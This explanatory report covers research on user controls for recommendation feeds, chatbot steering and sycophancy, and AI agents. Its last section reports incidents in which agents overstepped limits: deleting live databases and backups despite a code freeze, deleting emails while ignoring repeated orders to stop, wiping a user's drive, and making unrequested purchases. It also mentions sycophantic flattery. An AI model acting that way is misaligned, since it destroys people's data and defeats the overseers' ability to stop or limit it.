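Providers don't publish how much each signal counts, but an invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a feed keeps a score for cooking. It adds 1 for each cooking video the user watches, and subtracts 1 for each skip and 5 for each press of "Not interested". Someone who has watched 40 cooking videos could bring the score back to zero with 40 skips or eight presses. If they then watched ten more, the score would rise to 10 and the feed would start showing cooking videos again.

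With a graded control, users keep the rest of their personalised feed. They would lose it with an all-or-nothing control, such as the feed without profiling that EU law requires large platforms to offer.

### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested both kinds of signal with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They chose three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking videos are mostly harmless, while fitness and betting videos can be bad for some viewers. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify each video as on or off topic, based on its description, hashtags and similar details.

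The researchers needed accounts with the same history to compare skipping with pressing the button. They recorded the data that TikTok's app sent to the company about what one account had watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. When they checked, these clones got about as many cooking videos as the original account.

Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
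2. Four clones of that account tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
3. One account from each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

TikTok's software quickly detected the accounts' interests. In the first phase, cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything from the start, cooking made up 8.5% and each of the other topics 1.5%.

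A separate, smaller test gives the clearest comparison of the two signals. It covered only cooking and used two cloned accounts and 400 videos for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that used the button. Compared with continued watching, skipping cut cooking videos by about half, and using the button cut them by 84%. Accounts that used the button didn't differ significantly in their share of cooking videos from accounts with no history.

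The button's advantage was less clear in the main experiment, which had five runs for each topic. Both signals reduced how much of the topic appeared, but the button did significantly better than skipping in only ten of the 15 runs.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Topic came back after skipping | Topic came back after the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
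| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues counted a topic as having come back if the account that resumed watching got significantly more of it than the account that didn't. Their test was strict enough that 20 videos on one account and 10 on the other wouldn't have counted as a difference, so the table may leave out some smaller returns.

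The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only 5 of 15 after using the button. One reason may be that accounts that had used the button saw fewer videos on the topic, so they had fewer chances to start watching again.

Users won't always mind when a topic comes back. Someone tired of cooking videos in March may enjoy them again in June. But someone trying to give up betting might watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and still want TikTok to act on the earlier presses. TikTok's software gets the same signal from both. A setting that stayed in place until the user changed it would avoid the problem.

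TikTok also makes the button hard to find. Users have to hold a finger down on the video or open the "Share" menu, where few people would think to look.

The accounts in this audit behaved more consistently than people do. Each had one interest, never liked a video or followed anyone, and responded to every video on the topic in the same way. Real users might do better if they find new interests that replace the old one in their feeds, or worse if they forget to press the button or can't resist watching.

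Many TikTok users say the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results prove those users wrong. Even if only 4.75% of videos are on a topic, someone who watches 200 videos would see nine or ten about it. That hardly matters if the topic is cooking, but ten videos about extreme dieting could harm someone recovering from an eating disorder.

### Why two YouTube studies disagree

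Earlier research on YouTube produced two very different answers. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) also used test accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then used one method up to 40 times to try to remove that topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average. The share of videos attacking religion fell from 42% to 2%, while the share for the American political left fell only from 28% to 10%.

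None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The accounts always checked these recommendations by opening the same video, which was on the unwanted topic. Liu and colleagues suggest that the current video affects these recommendations more than the user's earlier actions do. Someone who wants to avoid a topic may therefore have to stop opening videos about it.

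The other study, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), involved 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the group Mozilla had randomly assigned them to. The researchers then checked whether later recommendations resembled the rejected video.

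| Control | Average fall in the topic on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Deleting a video from the watch history | 77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| Disliking a video already watched | 45% | 12% |

The number of presses probably explains much of the gap. The test accounts pressed "Not interested" repeatedly on one topic within a few hours. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos over almost seven months, or about five each across all subjects. In the cooking example, one press would only lower the score from 40 to 35.

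Mozilla also set a higher standard, counting every similar video that YouTube later recommended as a failure, even if the person had pressed the button only once, months earlier. Liu and colleagues checked the homepage straight after the last attempt, so they don't know how long the improvement would have lasted. Mozilla included recommendations beside a playing video, where both studies found that the controls worked less well.

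The volunteers also kept using YouTube normally, so some may have rejected one horror video and watched another the next day. The test accounts did nothing that could undo their feedback.

The studies agree much more closely about "Don't recommend channel", perhaps because one use gives the complete instruction and repeating it adds little. It doesn't block other channels that cover the same topic. In the study by Liu and colleagues, almost all the unwanted videos that remained after its use came from channels the account hadn't yet blocked. YouTube also didn't always follow the instruction. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, recommendations from a rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%, when users would have expected none.

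Liu and colleagues' study gives a better idea of what the "Not interested" button can do, while Mozilla's gives a better idea of what people get from it in ordinary use. Both used data from 2022 or earlier, so neither describes YouTube as it is now.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard, saying in a statement reported by 9to5Google that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. That worry is reasonable for news, but less so for horror films. A person who presses "Not interested" on a horror trailer could mean that trailer, that channel or all horror, and the button gives them no way to say which. Still, Liu and colleagues found that enough presses could remove most of a topic, at least from the homepage.

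### How often people use the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and weighted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult users in the United States. About 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed, and 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about "Dislike", which was one of the least effective controls in both studies.

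Among people who knew about the "Not interested" button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had tried it. If people with unwanted recommendations are as likely as others to know about the button (56%), then about 46% of them have ever used it (0.56 × 0.83).

Real users, at least on Kuaishou, flag videos much less often than the test accounts on TikTok, which flagged every video on the topic. De Toni and colleagues found that only 29% of Kuaishou users flagged any videos in a month. Of those, 60% flagged fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw. The typical person in this group watched about 4,600 videos, so that would be fewer than five flags in a month.

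This is partly because flagging a video on Kuaishou takes several taps. Flagging may also seem pointless, since about 8% of the people who flagged videos later saw one of them again.

People gave feedback more often when Mozilla's extension gave them a more convenient button. Its "Stop Recommending" button takes one click from a recommendation, while YouTube's own controls take at least two. People with the new button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's controls. A few very active users made that comparison unreliable, but without them the rates were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference. People with the button didn't watch fewer videos.

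The volunteers had installed an extension to study unwanted recommendations, so most people would press the button less often. But the button still roughly doubled feedback, even in this already motivated group. TikTok's "Not interested" button would probably help more users if it were on the screen, even if TikTok didn't change how the feedback works.

### Feeling in control

People can't reliably tell whether a control works. DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective* reports that about 39% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls had changed nothing. Mozilla's experiment found that every control had some effect, but a person who sees eight unwanted videos instead of nine is unlikely to notice.

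People can also believe a control works when it doesn't. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". For some of them, the slider only shuffled the posts at random. This group was still more satisfied than people with no slider, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When posts didn't fit the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

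*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up that shares three authors with the original study, found a much smaller effect. A strong placebo effect would be worrying because a provider could keep users happy with controls that do nothing. In the follow-up, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working slider, some had a fake one, and others had none. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was only about 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale, between people with the working slider and people with no slider and a shuffled feed.

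Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. In the 2018 experiment, people saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones, so even the fake slider was useful to someone bored with the first ten. In the later experiment, people could just scroll to see more.

About 30% of people with a slider used it, and satisfaction rose only among those who did. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the fake slider raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. They think this happened because people expected the slider to work.

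Average satisfaction was about the same with either slider. A provider that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily have concluded that the sliders were equally good, although only one of them sorted the posts by popularity.

Research outside social media also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, some of whom chose between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it actually improved their chances. Unlike a slider, though, a lottery ticket has no label telling people that their choice will have an effect.

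Even a small amount of real control can make people more willing to accept an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) offered people money for accurate forecasts. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on an algorithm they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if they could make only very small changes.

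A little control also improved the participants' forecasts, because it led them to use an algorithm that was more accurate than they were. A feed, by contrast, has no correct answer to check it against, and the provider may want people to watch for longer than they would like. A slider that makes a small adjustment could lead users to put up with a feed that serves them badly.

### Sliders and written requests

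The newer controls let people describe what they want instead of reacting to one video at a time. For *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Shao and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China about problems with "Not interested" buttons. Thirteen found the options too vague, and 12 couldn't tell whether the platform had acted on their feedback. Eleven worried that something they wanted to hide for a while would disappear for good. One person liked horror videos during the day but hated getting them at night, a preference users can't express with a "Not interested" button.

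The researchers then built a tool that hides recommendations according to rules the user writes in ordinary language. It records what it hides and why, and the user can switch each rule on or off. Twenty-four people tried it for a week on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and the researchers judged that it helped participants say what they wanted to avoid and filter it out. The tool removes items after Zhihu has recommended them, so it works even if Zhihu ignores the user's feedback.

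People may still struggle to write good rules, because they don't foresee the awkward cases. Someone who asks for "no politics" may not have decided whether that includes a local planning dispute. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested an interview that leads people through such cases before it builds them a feed on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from descriptions they had written on their own. However, users have to sit through the interview, and many people who never open a settings page won't do that.

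Instagram has run much larger tests. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that expresses people's interests in words and lets people change those interests to steer their recommendations. In one randomised test of a new way of choosing topics, the number of interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by about 8%. Another test addressed "flooding", a likely side effect in which people who ask for more of something get far too much of it. When the system counted how much it had delivered for each interest in real time, instead of once a day, a measure of flooding fell by about 15%.

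Each test compared two versions of the system. The results show that the same request can produce a noticeably different feed depending on how the provider carries it out. They don't show how much a written request changes a feed compared with making no request.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes combining written requests with sliders. The user's settings would list every instruction they had given, with "up" and "down" buttons beside each one. A person who had asked for more science and then saw nothing else could turn that instruction down without deleting it. They could also remove an instruction months later if they no longer wanted it. The design, which is still only a proposal, would address two of the complaints from the Chinese interviews, since users could see what they had asked for and know that it wasn't permanent.

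TikTok has sliders for how much of a topic appears in the feed, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of whether they work. The cloning method of Kaplan and colleagues would suit such a test well. Researchers could make several copies of an account, set the slider to a different position on each, and count the videos on the topic. They would also need to check what replaced any videos the slider removed, and whether the setting still had an effect after the account had watched a few more videos on the topic.

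## Can a chatbot be adjusted by degrees?

Users can usually push a chatbot in the direction they want, but they have much less control over how far it goes. Other qualities of the reply often change too. A reply can become warmer, longer, simpler and less accurate at the same time, which makes a chatbot's controls harder to test than a feed's, where researchers can count videos.

### Four ways to change the replies

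A chatbot runs on a *language model*, software that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on everything in its input, including the user's latest message, the conversation so far and some text the user never sees. Part of that hidden text is the *system prompt*, instructions from the provider or from another company that built a product on the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that the system prompt takes precedence when it conflicts with a user's request.

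The simplest adjustment is a request in the conversation, such as "make that shorter". It stays in the input for the rest of the chat, but a new chat starts without it unless the chatbot has a memory feature. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT: details the user asked it to keep, and insights it draws from past chats. Memory is on unless the user turns it off, and OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects what to use from past chats.

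A chatbot adds a standing instruction to every conversation, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. Preset styles work in much the same way, but the provider writes the instruction. Claude has offered Normal, Learning, Concise, Explanatory and Formal. ChatGPT offers base styles such as Friendly, along with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. According to Neumann and colleagues, style settings usually add a prompt beneath the provider's system prompt, which they leave unchanged. A setting that looks like a dial may therefore do little more than add a sentence such as "be less warm".

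Standing instructions and styles last until the user changes them, but their effects can change sooner if the provider updates the model or the system prompt. In July 2025, xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, several times in one week, adding and removing instructions about political neutrality.

*Activation steering* changes the model's internal calculations instead of its input. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. To build a control for restaurant prices, researchers give the model examples of luxury and budget recommendations and work out how the activations differ. They store the difference as another list of numbers, the *steering vector* v. While the model writes a reply, software adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

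h(new) = h + d × v

A positive d pushes the reply towards luxury, a negative d pushes it towards budget options, and d = 0 has no effect. The effect lasts as long as the software keeps adding the vector. Users can't access the activations of a commercial chatbot, so they can steer it this way only if the provider gives them a control.

### When a standing instruction meets a new request

Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, tested 65 standing instructions about how a chatbot should find or present information, all shared by people on Reddit. They had GPT-5 Mini chat with GPT-5 Chat and look for replies that broke the instructions. GPT-5 Mini reported at least one failure for about 85% of the instructions. Two experts then read the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in 22% of them, and at least one did in 48%.

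GPT-5 Mini was searching for failures and sometimes provoked them, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. In one case, the instruction called for Australian spelling, but GPT-5 Mini explicitly prompted the chatbot to use American spelling. The experts' disagreement also shows that it can be hard to decide whether a chatbot has followed an instruction.

Complicated instructions often failed. One person wanted short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave full answers to both. It also followed the latest message over the standing instruction. When the standing instruction was to reply concisely and a message from GPT-5 Mini called for three paragraphs, GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs.

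Most people would probably want to be able to override their own earlier instructions to a chatbot. But that makes a standing instruction more like a default than a limit. A student who tells a chatbot never to write essays for them could probably undo the instruction with one message the night before a deadline.

Chatbots also adjust to people who haven't asked them to. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. When the researchers put a question about companies directly to the underlying models, with no user account, the recommendations included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Answers to a multiple-choice question about medicine also varied more in people's own accounts, where they covered all four options.

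The chat products may have system prompts that the direct test lacked, so we can't attribute the whole difference to personal history. The models are also old. Still, when a user dislikes a reply, something the chatbot has stored about them may have shaped it, and they may not know which detail to delete.

### A request as a direction and a distance

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how closely a model's changes to a text match a request. The method scores the text from 0 to 1 on several scales, so that each text is a point and each request is a *vector*, an arrow from the text's current scores to the scores the user wants.

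Suppose a text starts at 0.5 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, or (0.5, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.8, 0.5). The model produces a text at (0.7, 0.7). Chang and colleagues would calculate three measures, each of which is 0 for a perfect result:

- *Steering error* is the distance between the result and the target: √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.
- *Miscalibration* is how far the model overshot or undershot in the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. The text moved 0.2 of the wanted 0.3, so this is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33.
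- *Orthogonality* is the movement in directions the user didn't ask for, divided by the total distance moved: 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71.

Their scale for reading difficulty runs from 0 to 1, which covers American school grades 2.8 to 12.9. The user in the example therefore wanted to go from about grade 8 to grade 11, but got grade 10 and noticeably more formal prose. The drift in formality is a *side effect*, a change the user didn't ask for when adjusting something else.

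High orthogonality doesn't always mean a large side effect, because it measures the side effect as a share of the total movement. If the text had drifted by only 0.02 in formality and hadn't changed in difficulty, it would have scored 1, the worst possible result, although few readers would have noticed the drift.

### Larger models still changed too much

In the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and wrote 32 requests for each. The four scales were reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. Each request called for changes on three of them, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

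Choosing a random level on each scale would have given a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 0.429 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Larger models were better at judging how far to go. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the smaller version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the larger one.

Side effects barely improved. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718. That is almost the same as in the example, where the text's formality changed as much as its difficulty, though nobody had asked for a change in formality.

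When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make texts harder to read, it often made them more formal as well. Its median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. This could be a problem for a hospital that wants a letter to patients to be formal but easy to read.

The scales exaggerate some of the side effects. The formula for reading difficulty counts only words per sentence and syllables per word. In one case, a model made a news story less formal by adding slang and filler, which lengthened the sentences and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. Many readers would have found the result silly, but not nearly three grades harder. A person who asks for a harder text may also expect it to sound more formal, in which case the added formality isn't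 a mistake.

### Attempts to reduce side effects

Chang and colleagues told the smaller Llama 3.1 to leave everything else alone, but side effects remained severe. When they replaced that warning with specific editing advice, such as combining short sentences, the model got closer to the requested distance, but this didn't solve the side effects either.

Having the model write several versions and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts at each request, the smaller Llama reached a median steering error of 0.404, which beat a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The model could therefore write what the user wanted, but seldom did so on the first attempt. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of the number lowered the error by only 0.031 at most. Users who keep asking for another version also have to read each one themselves, whereas a computer can score 128 of them.

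Chang and colleagues also retrained the smaller model with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This test covered only difficulty and formality, and most requests changed just one of them.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
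| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved how far the model moved a text, but it didn't reduce average side effects. This comparison slightly favors the original model, which returned 13% of the texts unchanged, because an unchanged text counts as having no side effects.

Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that moved the two qualities in the same direction and requests that moved them in opposite directions. The gap narrowed mostly because side effects got worse for same-direction requests, whose average orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The average for opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

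### Tests from 2026

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the best chatbots are now far more capable. Most newer tests use small open models, so they don't show how precisely people can adjust the leading chatbots.

*GenCtrl* (2026) tested control in a setting close to ordinary use. The researchers asked a model for text at a particular level of formality, told it whether the result was too formal or too informal, and let it try again for up to five turns. Without examples, none of the three models could reliably reach every level, and all tended to produce formal text. Two did better after seeing five examples, though they sometimes overshot. Larger models were easier to control, as in the earlier study.

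Adjusting two traits at once is harder than adjusting one. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) scored six small models on how closely their text followed the requested level of a trait. Gemma-12B scored 0.97 when the request set one trait, but 0.42 when it also set a second trait to zero. The other five models' scores also fell. A user who changes warmth, enthusiasm and emoji together may therefore get less predictable results than someone who changes only one.

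Activation steering has similar limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering towards a broad concept usually left the quality of the reply intact. Steering style was harder, and in some replies the model achieved the style only by writing less fluently or ignoring part of the user's instruction. Most methods failed on the most detailed targets. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strength did not work on about a quarter of prompts, and steering strongly enough to work on them often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

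Xu and Sheng (2026) are more optimistic in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*. They found directions for a wide range of styles in more than a dozen models, and report that they could apply and combine these styles while preserving the models' core abilities. That fits the finding that broad changes are easier. But *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering could weaken some of a model's safeguards while leaving its general ability intact.

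Researchers have therefore begun to check for more kinds of side effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes tests of whether a steered model still answers the question, writes fluently, gets facts right and avoids bias. Users of a style setting would probably care more about problems in these areas than about a small drift in formality.

### Does a warmer chatbot agree too much?

OpenAI had good reason to let people choose ChatGPT's tone. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model so flattering that many people complained. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth when GPT-5 replaced it, and Sam Altman then promised a version that would act like a friend "only if you want".

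A setting can satisfy both groups only if it changes the tone and leaves the substance alone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that playing a more agreeable character made several small models more likely to endorse the user's opinions, though the effect varied a lot and some models showed no link or the reverse. The paper recommends adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable characters.

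Users can't tell from a slider's label which kind of warmth they will get. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini different degrees of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree. The paper distinguishes an assistant that is supportive but still offers gentle criticism from one that puts agreement first, even when that makes it less accurate. A user who sets warmth to "More" presumably wants the supportive kind.

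Outsiders could test whether the warmth setting affects only tone, as OpenAI intends, by asking ChatGPT the same 100 questions at each setting and comparing the length and accuracy of the answers. Including false statements in some questions would show whether ChatGPT agrees with them more often when the warmth is turned up.

### Giving people the slider

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) let users control activation steering directly. Fourteen people first rated their own preferences, for example between budget and luxury, and then used four versions of a chatbot for everyday planning, such as choosing gifts or restaurants. The researchers measured how well the chatbot's suggestions matched those ratings, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

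| Version | What the user does | Match with the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | Picks a point between −100 and 100 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | Chooses between pairs of replies before the chat starts | 0.59 |
| Automatic | Chats, while software adjusts the steering from their reactions | 0.26 |
| Words only | Describes what they want | 0.11 |

With only 14 participants, the difference between the slider and calibration means little. The words-only version was also a weak baseline, since it ran on a small model and didn't help people describe their preferences. Participants didn't rate any of the steered versions significantly higher than words alone for satisfaction or feeling in control. But all of them gave a steered version their top rating for how likely they were to use it again. Six preferred the slider, five the automatic version and three calibration.

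Some people liked the slider because it handled one preference, so they could use their messages for everything else. One participant objected that the chatbot might not treat a number on the scale as the user intended. Calibration avoids this problem by showing people actual replies, and one participant compared it to an eye test. But one person's calibration settled on a strong preference for budget gifts, and they had to keep asking for more expensive ones.

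Users could correct the mistake in words only because Bo and colleagues had chosen a suitable model. In earlier tests on five models, adding a sentence about the user's budget had a significant effect on only one while steering was on. With the other four, a badly set slider might have overridden what the user typed. The researchers also had to limit the slider's range because stronger steering spoiled the replies.

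In a much larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and keen to form a relationship. In a test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as steering increased, and its replies did not become noticeably less coherent.

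The researchers then assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. People liked moderately warm versions best. In the first conversation, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants didn't rate the warmer versions more helpful, and those who used them felt sadder when conversations ended.

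Participants couldn't change the chatbot's level of warmth, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen. But it suggests that users may choose a higher level on the first day than they would a month later. Since people usually leave settings unchanged, they could end up with a chatbot that suited them only at the start.

### Who customises a chatbot, and who wants to?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people change ChatGPT's warmth or write standing instructions, but recruitment figures from a study of people who had customised a chatbot give a rough idea. For *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) looked for participants on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, among people in the United States and Britain who had used ChatGPT or similar products. They asked these people whether they had personalised a chatbot in a lasting way, for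 example by writing custom instructions or creating their own character.

Of 1,071 people, 213 (about 20%) clearly said they had customised a chatbot. Sixteen of them had misunderstood what customising meant, and not counting their answers lowers the figure to about 18%. People who take online surveys probably know more about software than most, so the share of all users is likely to be lower. The figure also includes anyone who had ever customised a chatbot, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's daily figure for GPT-4o.

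Some of these people wanted emotional support or a more human style, while others wanted the chatbot to push back when they were wrong. Skjuve and colleagues warn that customising can create an illusion of control, because the provider still decides what users can change.

Many more people say they want control than seem to use it. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least weekly, about the system prompts that take precedence over users' own settings. About 79% wanted some influence over these prompts. The most popular choice, at 20%, was to set preferences without writing the prompt themselves. Another 15% wanted to choose between presets, and 14% wanted the prompt to adapt automatically.

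Only 8% wanted to edit the prompt without restrictions. One participant wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI", and worried about making the answers worse. Others feared that people would remove safeguards and get dangerous information, or that complete control could harm users with mental health problems. People who wanted full control said it would increase their autonomy and their trust in the system.

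Neumann and colleagues also asked when people wanted to make these changes. Of those who wanted influence, 47% chose a settings page they could open at any time, and 22% chose the moment when the chatbot does something unexpected. They may have picked the option that would interrupt them least, which isn't necessarily the one they would use. In Ofcom's trial on a mock social network, people rarely checked their settings unless a prompt appeared.

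## What do users need between letting an agent run and shutting it down?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's reply can ask for another one, but an AI agent may have sent an email or deleted a folder before the user sees anything. Even a stop button that works may therefore be pressed too late to prevent the action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, an agent mainly for programmers, works each turn before it stops. Half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

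A user who doesn't want to approve every action can set limits before the agent starts, check on it while it works, or undo its changes afterwards. Setting limits and undoing changes seem most useful because they don't depend on the user watching. Permission prompts are very common, but they protect people much less than they seem to.

### Twelve kinds of failure

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) studies 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. Its definition of "agent" includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of the incidents, the agent had low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in every step. In the other 242, it had high autonomy, meaning that the agent led and the user only handed over the task, approved proposals or looked at the results. This division is coarser than the five roles from operator to observer, but news reports rarely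 give enough detail for a finer one.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One incident can count under several.

| Kind of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
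| **Insufficient control:** users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| **No timely intervention:** users can see the problem but have no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| **Failed intervention:** users try to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and it doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
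| **No effective repair:** people can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| The agent keeps or extends permissions beyond their purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The four kinds in bold concern control most directly. Two cases illustrate insufficient control. Make Design, a feature of the design software Figma, kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, and Figma disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower way to stop the copying. A coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database even though the company's founder had ordered a freeze on all changes.

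Sometimes users have no time to act. A coding agent working on a routine task for the company PocketOS deleted its live database and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion.

An agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of a director of AI alignment at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, she had lost more than 200 emails.

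Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear temporary files from one project, but it deleted an entire section of a user's hard drive. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common each failure is. The databases depend on public reports, which probably favour severe harm, consumer products and English-language stories. The search also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the databases would contain about 230 more relevant records, though none of the 23 required a new category.

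Users had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. Some of this gap may come from newer products or from what journalists chose to cover, because most high-autonomy incidents are recent. It still makes sense that people have less chance to intervene when an agent takes several steps alone. Any of the 12 failures can also happen at low autonomy. For example, a German man couldn't stop his Alexa from playing loud music at 2 am while he was out, and the police had to enter his flat and unplug it.

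### Written instructions and enforced limits

The code freeze at Replit was a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had also received one, to "confirm before acting". An agent receives such instructions as text, along with its task, and weighs them against everything else it has read.

Software outside the model enforces a permission limit by checking each action and blocking any that the user hasn't allowed. For example, a prepaid card with $50 on it limits an agent's spending even if the agent fails to follow an instruction to spend no more than $50.

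*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of those, it ignored an instruction it had been given, and in 28, the software had dropped the instruction from the agent's input while shortening a long session. Some reports involved both problems. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they can't follow instructions that the software has removed from their input.

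Limits on what agents can do could have prevented some of the harm in the 695 incidents. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that could only report back would have given him a list. PocketOS would have kept its database if the key had worked only for managing domains.

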